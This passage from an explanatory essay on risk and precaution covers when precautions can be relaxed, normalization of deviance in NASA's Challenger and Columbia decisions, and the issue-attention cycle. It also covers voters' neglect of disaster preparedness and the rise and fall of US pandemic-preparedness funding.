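1. Is the danger still the one the record describes? If the technology or its uses have changed, only the years since the change count in full.
2. What happened where the precaution was missing? Similar places that did less are the best comparison, as Italy was for Y2K. Otherwise, people can suspend the precaution somewhere small, provided they could undo the harm.
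3. Has anyone looked for hidden failures? Chrysler's clock test and Cambridge's inspection are good models.
4. How far has the estimated risk fallen, and is the cut any larger than that?

By this test, people could reasonably have relaxed about embedded chips, the small computers inside lifts and machinery, by the end of 1999. A year earlier, the projected failure rate was 2–3%, but testing in the last quarter of 1999 put it at 0.001%. California's 2011 cut fails the test because the risk had not fallen, and it would have failed even if covid-19 had never come.

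Too much precaution is also costly. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a precaution would halve its annual probability. If that probability is 0.63%, the estimate after 50 years without a disaster, the precaution is worth up to about $310 million a year. Someone who used the 6% ceiling as an estimate would pay up to $3 billion a year. The error grows when people combine several ceilings, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. If any of five parts could destroy a factory and none has failed in 50 years, five separate ceilings of 6% imply a risk of up to 27%. But the factory as a whole has also gone 50 years without a disaster, so its ceiling is 6%.

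A hurried precaution can also cause damage. Hendrix and Faler cite a run of outages in November 2026, including at Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration, as a sign that the rush to patch software is causing failures, though the link is unproven for most of the outages.

Quiggin attributes the overspending on Y2K to lopsided blame. Officials who recommended waiting would have taken the blame for any failure, while those who recommended repairing everything could credit the repairs if nothing happened. Waiting to fix problems until they occur doesn't work for a catastrophe that nobody could reverse, so the case for spending in advance is much stronger there. But officials face the same lopsided blame in those cases, and they have little reason to find out afterwards whether they spent too much. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on Y2K, and its government's 17-page report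 on the programme did not compare the costs with the benefits.

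## How do organisations come to treat warning signs as normal?

NASA flew 24 space shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. On the next launch, on 28 January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart, killing all seven people on board. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights are compatible with a risk of losing the shuttle as high as about 12% per flight. But NASA had better evidence than the number of safe flights. Ships recovered the shuttle's two booster rockets from the sea after almost every flight, and the engineers who took them apart kept finding burnt seals.

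The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA interpreted that evidence in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because nothing bad has followed.

### How burnt seals became acceptable

The boosters came in sections, and two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each "field joint" between them, with the secondary ring as a backup for the primary. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986), so the original standard was no damage.

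Some engineers doubted the design before the shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, pressure made the joint open slightly when it should have closed, which could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" and recommended a redesign, but NASA settled for larger rings and thicker shims.

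On the space shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary O-ring in a booster joint. Nobody raised it at the review before the third flight. In December 1982 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center conceded that the backup ring might not work and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch.

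Hot gas burned primary rings in two joints on the tenth flight, in February 1984. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA approved the next flight based on this margin of about 5%. Reviewers now asked whether the damage was within limits, although the original design had allowed none.

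Vaughan found the same five steps in each round. A warning sign appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each round started from the risk officials had accepted in the previous one, so the level of accepted risk could rise substantially without anyone proposing a large change.

One safety check made the damage more common. Technicians tested the seals by pumping air between the rings. In 1984 they raised the pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, because putty could hide a leak at lower pressures. The air blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas through. According to the commission's flight records, field joints were damaged on one of the first nine flights and on six of the next fifteen. Engineers at both organisations knew about this side effect and accepted it to get a more reliable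 check.

In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its booster joints at 53°F, the coldest yet, and gas got past the primary O-rings in two field joints. Thiokol, which made the boosters, called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". Its analysis ran to 18 pages at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, but the version at NASA headquarters was one page long and left out temperature.

Three months later, a primary ring in a nozzle joint, lower down the booster, never sealed and burned to a depth of 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The secondary ring also burned, but it held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it six times in a row.

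### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall to the low 20s Fahrenheit overnight. Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that they opposed launching with the joints below 53°F, because they feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly. In a bench test the previous year, a ring at 75°F had lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds as the gap widened, and a ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes.

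According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior of them, told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had argued hardest for delay, testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching.

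Contractors normally had to show NASA that they were ready to fly. That night, Lund said, his team found itself trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not. This was impossible to prove because, as Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out, five of the joints held the next day. The two officials at the top of the launch chain never heard about the argument.

### What the full chart would have revealed

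The people on the call discussed the temperature record, but only for the seven flights with damaged field joints. The temperatures for those flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest flight had the most damaged rings and the warmest had the next most, so there seemed to be no trend. They had left out the flights without joint damage because they thought those flights contained no information about the effect of temperature.

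*Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), by Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, adds those flights back into the analysis. Cherry reprints its introduction in *Challenger*.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with boosters recovered | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 |

Suppose temperature made no difference, so that the seven damaged flights were a random selection from the 23. The chance that they would include all four of the coldest is

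(7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20) = 1/253

The higher leak-check pressure might explain the damage instead of the cold, because all four cold flights came after the increase. But repeating the calculation for only the fifteen flights after the increase, six of which had damage, gives 1 in 91. Both figures overstate the case a little, because anyone drawing the line between 63 and 66°F has already seen which flights had damage. Still, the evidence was much stronger than Thiokol suggested in its final message to NASA, which called the temperature data inconclusive.

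Dalal and colleagues estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the temperature of *Challenger*'s joints, compared with about 2% at 60°F. The estimate is very uncertain because they had to extend the trend 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight. If 13% is roughly right, *Challenger* was likely to return safely, and Mulloy could then have cited a successful launch at 31°F the next time an engineer worried about the cold.

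### *Columbia* and the foam

Seventeen years later, NASA lost *Columbia* and its crew of seven in a similar way. About 82 seconds after launch in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and punctured the front edge of the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return to Earth.

The original design rules required that the space shuttle's fuel tank shed no debris, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003). On the first flight, in 1981, debris damage forced NASA to replace more than 300 heat-shield tiles. Shuttles kept coming back with dents, an average of 143 each, and staff came to see foam loss from the tank as a maintenance problem. When a large piece of foam came off in 1983, NASA repaired the tiles and closed the case without fixing the cause.

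NASA officials' labels for problems made repetition sound reassuring. A problem was "in-family" if engineers had seen it before and believed they understood it. In 1992 one NASA office classified a foam strike as an accepted risk, while another classified the same loss of foam as not a safety issue. In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the incident a lower status than earlier cases and postponed the deadline for corrective action until after *Columbia*'s flight. They were also under pressure to deliver a space station module by February 2004, with a shuttle budget and workforce more than 40% smaller than a decade earlier.

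Two decades of dented tiles were fairly good evidence about what foam did to tiles, but much weaker evidence about what it would do to the wing's front edge. The edge was made of a different material, and NASA had never tested how this kind of foam strike would affect it.

NASA made real changes after *Challenger*, but they did not last. NASA created a central safety office, Vaughan writes in *System Effects*, but safety staff at the individual space centres were still funded by the activities they were supposed to check. Later budget decisions by Congress and the White House undid other improvements. Vaughan thinks we cannot know how much of the decline came from people forgetting *Challenger*, so *Columbia* is only partial evidence for a cycle of panic and neglect.

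The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had normalized foam strikes just as it had normalized burnt O-rings. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that Vaughan largely wrote the chapter making this comparison, so it is not fully independent support for her theory. The board also found that the cases differed in an important way, because booster engineers wrote increasingly worried memos before *Challenger* and nobody left a similar record about foam.

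### Drift under pressure

An organisation can also approach disaster without anyone noticing a warning sign. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as taking place within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second gives staff more work than they will bear, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe.

Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and workers look for easier ways to do the job to avoid an unmanageable workload. People constantly try small variations and keep those that save money or effort. Both pressures push the organisation towards the boundary of safe operation. People notice when a budget is tight or a shift is tiring, but they get little feedback about the safety boundary until someone crosses it. Safety campaigns push the other way, which suggests that the drift will resume when a campaign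 ends.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers, timetable and crew worked in different departments and had each, at different times, made savings that were sensible for their own part of the work. None of them could see how these savings combined. At NASA, by contrast, engineers repeatedly examined the known problem before flights and signed forms accepting it.

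The drift model is easier to illustrate than to test, because it is hard to measure how far an organisation is from an accident that has not happened. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation built from Rasmussen's assumptions. The simulation therefore shows that those assumptions can produce drift, but not that real organisations behave this way. Rasmussen also observed that people often adapt to a safety improvement in ways that cancel it. Drivers with better brakes, for instance, may drive faster.

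### Why a lucky escape can reassure people

Experiments suggest that individuals are also too reassured by near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of a fictional space mission. Participants rated the manager almost as well when the mission escaped failure only by luck as when nothing went wrong, and worse when the same decisions ended in failure. In another task, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to keep driving a Mars rover when a storm might damage it.

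Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. People took fewer precautions afterwards if they saw it as a disaster that did not happen, which suggested resilience, and more if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, which suggested vulnerability. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes, cruises and deep-water oil drilling, but these were mostly choices in imagined situations, which are very different from years of engineering reviews.

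In 1985, NASA and Thiokol could interpret the failure of a nozzle seal as a sign of resilience, because the backup ring had held, or as a sign of vulnerability, as Boisjoly did. He wrote that July that if a primary ring failed the same way in a field joint, where the backup was unreliable, the result could be "loss of human life". His interpretation was better because he considered whether the safeguard would work again where NASA would need it.

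### Did managers knowingly take the risk?

*Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, says the commission decided that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan rejects the popular version of this view, in which managers under pressure knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. According to a summary by Psych Safety, she argues that they followed the rules and sincerely believed the shuttle was safe to fly.

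Good evidence supports her view. NASA stopped flying for problems it recognised as dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct, so managers did not put launching above all else. Several of them still believed the backup ring would work in all but the worst cases. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions, within the range of past experience.

The record for 1985 is harder to reconcile with sincere belief. In October Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, opened a report on the effort to fix the seals with the word "HELP!" He told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it solved the problem. In December Thiokol asked NASA to close its file on the problem while engineers were still working on it. When the commission asked why, Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who had drafted the request, answered, "Because I was asked to do it."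 Five days before the launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake.

Normalization of deviance therefore explains the years up to 1984 better than it explains 1985. By then the managers closest to the joint knew there was a risk, thought it was small, and had strong reasons not to look too hard for evidence that it was large. This was more blameworthy than an honest mistake, but they did not believe they were putting lives in serious danger.

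Feynman compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. The Columbia board thought this unfair, since someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent. The board was probably right about what managers believed. But Feynman was also criticising them for treating each safe return as a reason to lower the standard slightly for the next flight, and that criticism holds whether or not they recognised the danger.

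### When the label fits

Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. Every shuttle mission produced many anomalies, and investigators working back from an accident know which one mattered. Researchers also tend to study disasters, so nobody has counted the tolerated faults that never hurt anyone. Rasmussen points out that workers rarely follow written instructions exactly, so it is easy to find a broken rule after any accident.

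Predictions written down beforehand offer some protection against hindsight. Thiokol had predicted that damage would not exceed 0.090 inches, but seven months before the accident, engineers opened the nozzle joint and measured more than that. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, told Mulloy that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joint too. He replied that a weaker leak check had let a bad seal through on the nozzle, and that the field joints already had the stronger check. This was a reasonable hypothesis, but NASA kept flying without knowing whether it was the whole explanation.

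A case should meet four conditions to count as normalization of deviance. The group must have had a safety standard before departures from it began. Its members must have known about repeated departures. They must have come to treat these as acceptable, for example by changing a limit or a classification. Their main reason must have been that nothing bad had happened, rather than a test or an understanding of the cause.

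A group that has been lucky so far can meet all four conditions without a disaster, and a disaster can also happen to a group that meets none of them. California's 2011 stockpile cut does not qualify, because officials were short of money and had not concluded from the quiet years that masks were unnecessary. An AI company that loosened its release tests because better tests had replaced them would not qualify either.

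The fourth condition is the hardest to judge, because engineers should learn from experience, and some original standards are too strict. Hot gas also reached the O-rings in the older Titan rocket, which its designers had not intended, but by 1984 more than a thousand of its joints had flown without a failure. The board found that NASA had tolerated the foam problem "without sufficient engineering justification", and the missing wing test supports that finding. The case of the shuttle's O-rings is less clear until mid-1985, because Thiokol had supported its limit with a calculation and a laboratory test. After a ring burned far past that limit, the case for flying depended much more on every shuttle having come back.

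The years before the *Challenger* launch are a better example of treating warning signs as normal than the launch decision itself. The shuttle had never flown with a booster joint at 31°F, and the engineers who knew the joint best objected at once. But by then they had to argue against a record of 24 successful flights.

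## Why does political attention to a risk rise and then fall?

Political attention to a risk usually rises after an event makes the danger visible. It falls when people get discouraged, think someone has dealt with the problem, or turn to a newer issue. In between, governments often create an agency or pass a law, and how well the risk is managed afterward depends heavily on whether that agency or law still works once the public has lost interest.

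### Downs's five stages

The best-known account of this pattern is by the economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. He argued that public concern about most domestic crises follows a regular "issue-attention cycle" and does not simply track how bad the problem is. The cycle has five stages:

1. Before the public notices the problem, some experts or interest groups may already be alarmed. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they are later, when everyone is talking about them.
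2. Dramatic events alarm the public. People are also enthusiastic, because politicians are under pressure to say that the country can solve the problem fairly quickly.
3. People gradually realise what a solution would cost. It would take a lot of money and also sacrifices from those who benefit from the way things are. Drivers cause much of the smog, for example, but they like having cars.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject that frightens them, and others get bored. By now a newer issue has usually reached the second stage.
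5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes from the second stage almost always survive. The Office of Economic Opportunity, which dated from the War on Poverty of the 1960s, was still running when Downs wrote, on much less money than it would have needed to reduce poverty decisively.

Downs thought that a problem is prone to this cycle if it hurts a minority (usually less than 15% of the population), results from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and isn't exciting or has stopped being exciting. Americans were interested in the causes of the 1960s riots while television showed the riots every night, but much less interested afterwards.

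Rare catastrophes have the first and third features to an extreme degree, because in most years a flood or a pandemic hurts almost nobody and there is no disaster for the news to film.

Downs was writing during a surge of concern about pollution. In 1965 Gallup asked Americans which three of ten national problems most needed the government's attention, and 17% chose pollution, according to the magazine Resources. In April 1970, just after Earth Day, 53% did.

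The later history of that concern fits his account only in part. A later article in *Resources* argued that by the 1990s large majorities of Americans supported a substantial commitment to the environment, which was not true around 1970. The National Academies' *Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* (1996) cites a distinction between salience and strength made by Robert Cameron Mitchell, who studied public attitudes to the environment. Salience is how much immediate interest people take in an issue, and strength is how firmly they care about it. Salience can fade while strong support remains. Polls on the country's most important problem measure salience, so they can make a settled commitment look like neglect.

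Interest may also fall because the problem is getting better. In what political scientists call the thermostatic model, people ask for less action once the government has acted, much as a thermostat turns off the heating in a warm room. There is some evidence from American states that concern about water pollution fell when policy made the water cleaner. This kind of decline is justified, but it looks the same as boredom in an opinion poll, and researchers can distinguish the two only by measuring the pollution itself.

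### What happens to the agencies

Downs relied on his own impressions of American politics, without quantitative data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of his account. Peters and Hogwood recorded every change they could find in the structure of the US federal government from March 1933 to July 1982. They found 2,071 cases in which an organisation was founded, reorganised, replaced, or abolished without a successor.

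Government organisational activity had a clear peak decade in almost every policy area, such as the 1940s for defence, the 1960s for welfare and the 1970s for energy. Peters and Hogwood compared these peaks with 79 Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. Activity and public concern peaked in the same decade in seven of twelve policy areas, and activity peaked a decade after concern in four more. Welfare was the only area where activity peaked before concern.

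Peters and Hogwood's tables imply about 790 foundings of government organisations, 970 replacements or reorganisations, and 310 abolitions. The government was therefore about three times as likely to replace or reorganise an existing organisation as to abolish it. In commerce, which included labour agencies, replacements and reorganisations rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood think this is partly because governments make mistakes when they create many organisations in a hurry, and later have to fix them. The environment, Downs's own example, was an exception. From 1970 to mid-1982 the government abolished eleven environmental organisations and replaced or reorganised only five, though these numbers are small.

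Downs also claimed that a problem gets more attention after the cycle than before it. Peters and Hogwood agreed, because organisational activity in the five areas they could compare averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. But their final "decade" lasted twelve and a half years. Per year, transport had fewer organisational changes after its 1960s peak (about 1.8) than before it (about 2.2). The other four areas still fit the claim.

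The number of organisations is a poor measure of vigilance. The Army Corps of Engineers greatly changed its approach to the environment without changing its structure much, and an agency can keep its name and offices while losing the money or the will to enforce rules.

### Why policy changes in jumps

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain the same bursts of activity differently. Under their theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy in most areas barely changes for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. They stress that stability is the normal condition, even though some area of policy is always going through a large change (Jones and Baumgartner 2006, *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory*).

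Political attention to a risk rises and falls partly because a legislature can debate only a few issues at a time. It leaves the rest to small groups of officials, companies and campaigners who mostly agree with each other. These specialists often describe their subject as technical or largely solved, which discourages outsiders from getting involved. When a scandal or a new argument brings outsiders in, they ask different questions, and the old arrangement can collapse quickly.

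The other part is friction. A new law needs committee time, votes and money, and its opponents can block it at several points. Suppose the right budget for some danger grows by $10 million a year, but passing a new budget is so difficult that legislators act only when the shortfall reaches $100 million. The budget will stay the same for nine years and then jump. This will look like neglect followed by panic, even though the danger grew steadily and nobody forgot about it.

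*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig et al., 2009) found that friction increases at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. This makes sense, since a politician can raise a subject in a speech much more easily than change government spending on it.

Budgets follow the pattern that the theory predicts. Annual changes in US federal spending between 1800 and 2004 cluster tightly around zero, with few moderate changes and a small number of enormous ones. Researchers have found similar patterns in other countries. An imaginary budget shows how far this is from a bell curve. It stays the same in 96 years out of 100, rises by 50% in two and falls by 50% in two, so the standard deviation of its annual changes is 10%. On a bell curve with the same standard deviation, a change of at least 50% in either direction would happen about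 once in 1.7 million years.

Statisticians measure this with kurtosis, which for annual changes x with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

average of (x − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the imaginary budget has a kurtosis of 25.

The theory describes this pattern much better than it predicts when the next jump will come or in which direction. Wars and recessions also cause sudden changes in spending, so the shape of the distribution doesn't prove that attention and friction produced it.

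### Windows and focusing events

John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a large policy change needs a problem that officials recognise, a workable proposal, and politicians who want to act. These develop separately and come together only occasionally, in what he called a policy window. Windows can close quickly, so advocates do best if they have a proposal ready before one opens.

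Disasters open some of these windows. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which are sudden, visible harms that put a problem on the political agenda. Hurricane Katrina was one for California, though the flooding was 1,500 miles away. In January 2005 a state report had warned of catastrophic floods in the Central Valley, where the levees were in poor condition. Katrina struck New Orleans that August, and in 2006 Californians approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, including $3 billion for the valley's levees. Healy and Malhotra (2009) point out in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* that the measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, which would get little of the work. California's rivers were no more dangerous than a year earlier, but voters had now seen what happens when levees fail.

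In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2% called hurricane and flood protection their top concern. The fall was probably smaller than it looks, because the earlier figure included second choices and some repairs had been made in the meantime. The city's experience after Hurricane Betsy in 1965 is more worrying. The federal government began a large project to improve the levees, due to be finished in 1978. Officials postponed the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so it was unfinished when Katrina hit. As Downs would expect, the project continued for decades after the public lost interest, but it still failed to protect the city.

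Healy and Malhotra found that federal relief spending in American counties rose with disaster damage between 1988 and 2004, but they found no significant rise in spending on preparedness. Katrina, which led to a levee project, may have been an exception because of its size and the amount of news coverage.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra's main question was whether voters give politicians any reason to prepare. They combined disaster damage, federal spending and presidential election results for almost all of the 3,141 US counties, over five elections from 1988 to 2004, and estimated

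incumbent party's vote share = β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share + county effect + year effect

The county effect controls for a county's constant features, such as being on a flood plain, and the year effect controls for whatever affected the whole country in that election. The βs therefore show how a county's vote changed when its spending changed by more or less than spending elsewhere.

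Relief won votes. The estimate for relief was 0.454, and spending enters as the natural logarithm of dollars per person plus one, so an increase from $1 to $10 per person was worth

0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points

That is about one extra vote for every $27,000. Healy and Malhotra detected no votes gained from preparedness spending. Relief won votes only when it was paid directly to individuals, such as farmers, and not when it went to local governments for things like clearing debris. This might explain why levees win so few votes, but Healy and Malhotra could not test this well because almost no preparedness money goes to individuals.

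Preparedness was nevertheless a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two presidential terms reduced disaster damage in the next term by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per term, so this saved about $49.4 million. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million, and each dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in a single term. To add up the savings in later terms, they assumed 4% interest a year and that preparations lose 6% of their value each year. Each term's saving is then worth the previous one's divided by 1.48, and the total is

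7.37/1.48 + 7.37/1.48² + 7.37/1.48³ + … = 7.37/0.48 ≈ $15

This figure is very uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the saving in a single term, and the real range is probably wider, because the calculation treats each county's damage as independent even though neighbouring counties suffer the same storms. The figure is also an average, so if governments do the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will save less than the last one. Preparedness could still be a good investment if it saved much less than $15 per dollar.

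Between 1985 and 2004, the U.S. federal government spent about $195 million a year on disaster preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief. Preparedness spending also fell relative to relief, from 28 cents per dollar in the three years before the 1988 election to 5 cents in the three years before the 2004 election. Officials at the federal disaster agency told Healy and Malhotra that most of the criticism after the big disasters of 1989 to 1992 had been about slow help for victims.

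The "not in my term of office" problem may be only part of the reason for this imbalance. Voters didn't reward preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term either, and they rewarded relief two or three years before the election about as much as relief in the final year. Voters may not have known about the projects. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research in which opposition to preparedness spending came from poor information about its advantages over relief rather than from a lack of experience with disasters.

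Publicity might help politicians win votes for disaster preparation. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses, and participants valued it. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9% better in those counties than elsewhere between 1996 and 2000. Healy and Malhotra consider this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways.

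### Fear of nuclear war

Downs's account and punctuated equilibrium theory differ most on what remains after a surge of attention. Downs expected agencies to survive without enough money to solve the problem. Baumgartner and Jones expect a surge to replace one stable arrangement with another, which lasts because the friction that delayed the change also makes the new policy hard to undo. American concern about nuclear war is a good test because both public opinion and policy changed a great deal.

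*From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that 64% of Americans in 1959 named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but only 16% did by 1965. In 1969, when Gallup let people name two or three problems, 2% mentioned nuclear war and 63% mentioned Vietnam.

Much of the earlier fear was of fallout from weapons tests. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away, and by 1959 radioactive strontium was turning up in American wheat and milk. A campaign against testing grew, with the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) as its largest group, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made nuclear war seem close. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop all tests except those underground, and interest collapsed almost at once. The Student Peace Union's convention had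 attracted hundreds a few years before, but only 25 delegates came in the spring of 1964, and the organisation disbanded.

Public interest faded much as in Downs's fourth stage, but mostly for different reasons. Downs thought interest falls because people discover how much a solution would cost. Boyer's explanation is nearly the opposite, that the treaty persuaded people the problem was being solved. With tests underground, there was also nothing to see on television and no new fallout scare in the news. Enthusiasm for nuclear power made nuclear technology seem more benign. Deterrence theory, which held that neither side would attack because the other could destroy it in return, was reassuring and hard for outsiders to argue with. The peace movement, including SANE, also turned its attention to the Vietnam War. Downs did describe such competition between issues, but the war can't have started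 the decline, because the major escalation in Vietnam came in February 1965. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* adds that some activists were exhausted after a decade of campaigning.

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton offered a more general explanation, which he called psychic numbing, in which people deaden their feelings about annihilation because they cannot live normally while thinking about it. Downs describes something similar in his fourth stage. But as Boyer points out, the weapons existed throughout, so numbing alone cannot explain why Americans worried in 1959, stopped by 1965 and started again in the late 1970s.

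Policy was closer to what Baumgartner and Jones would predict. The test ban lasted, and the United States and the Soviet Union never resumed testing in the atmosphere. The rest of nuclear policy was also stable, but that was less reassuring. The United States carried out more tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and both countries kept building more destructive weapons. A small circle of strategists, unknown to most people, dominated the debate about how to use them.

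Neither theory fits the treaties that came later. In 1968 governments agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles and missile defences. Hardly anyone was naming nuclear war as a leading problem at the time of either agreement, so diplomats could evidently make some progress without public pressure. Boyer thought this progress was mostly for show, because the superpowers took weapons out of service only to replace them with better ones.

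He found little objective basis for the public's complacency, but he acknowledged that the danger depends on how likely countries are to use their weapons as well as on how many they have. Relations between the superpowers did improve after 1963. People also had good reason to stop worrying about strontium in their milk, because the treaty had largely dealt with it. But fallout had been the part of the nuclear danger that reached them at home. Once it was gone, they had much less to remind them of the missiles, which remained in place and were still improving.

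## What has happened to pandemic-preparedness funding after each scare?

American spending on pandemic preparedness jumps after a scare and then shrinks for years, though it has usually stayed above its earlier level. The pattern has changed since covid-19, because the government has deliberately tried to cut preparedness even though it still remembers the pandemic.

### The grants that followed the anthrax letters

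In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American senators and news organisations, and five people died. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had about $0.3 billion that year for defence against biological threats. By 2005 it had about $4 billion, according to a government chart, *HHS Biodefense Funding*. Much of the increase went to the states. HHS (2003) announced $1.4 billion for their health departments and hospitals in one year.

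Two grant programmes from that period are still running, so they provide an unusually long record of what happens between scares. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, gives Public Health Emergency Preparedness grants to health departments for laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency planning. The Hospital Preparedness Program does similar work with hospitals and ambulance services.

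The figures below for 2016 and earlier come from Homeland Security Today's *States’ Public Health Emergency Preparedness Impacted By Budget Cuts*. The 2024 figure comes from *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) by GAO, Congress's auditor, and the 2025 figure comes from *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* by the advocacy group Trust for America’s Health. The last column shows the figures adjusted for inflation using the consumer price index. Years are US fiscal years, which start in October.

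| Programme and year | Dollars at the time | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Health department grants, 2002 (peak) | $940 million | $1,680 million |
| Health department grants, 2016 | $651 million | $870 million |
| Health department grants, 2025 | $735 million | $735 million |
| Hospital programme, 2004 (peak) | $515 million | $880 million |
| Hospital programme, 2016 | $255 million | $340 million |
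| Hospital programme, 2024 | $240 million | $250 million |

Funding for the hospital programme peaked the year after SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease, spread from China to more than two dozen countries. Bird flu, swine flu and Ebola caused alarm over the next twelve years, but by 2016 funding for both programmes was still far below its peak. The health department grants have since recovered some of the loss in cash terms, but not in buying power, which is 56% lower than in 2002. The hospital programme has lost about 72% of its buying power.

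Even in cash terms, funding may not have recovered. Congress provided $735 million for the health department grants in 2025, but CDC keeps part of that money for its own work, and the awards that reached states and cities in 2024 came to $654 million. If the 2016 figure also counts awards, the grants have not grown since then. The hospital figures have a similar problem. *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) lists $307 million for the hospital programme in 2026, probably because that budget line covers more than the awards to states.

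Some of the decline may have been reasonable. A state has to equip a laboratory or write its first emergency plan only once, so the early years should have cost more. But nobody can check whether states stayed prepared as funding fell. HHS has listed 19 capabilities that states and hospitals need in an emergency, such as treating thousands of patients at once, but GAO found that it does not collect information on which states have them. So for much of this period, budgets are the only guide, though a rough one, to how prepared the country is.

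### What emergency money leaves behind

When an outbreak arrives, Congress usually passes a one-off emergency law. The Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026) lists about $2 billion for CDC and its state and local partners after swine flu appeared in 2009, $1.77 billion for Ebola in December 2014 and $394 million for Zika in 2016. For covid-19, CDC received $25.2 billion directly and administered more than $40 billion in other grants.

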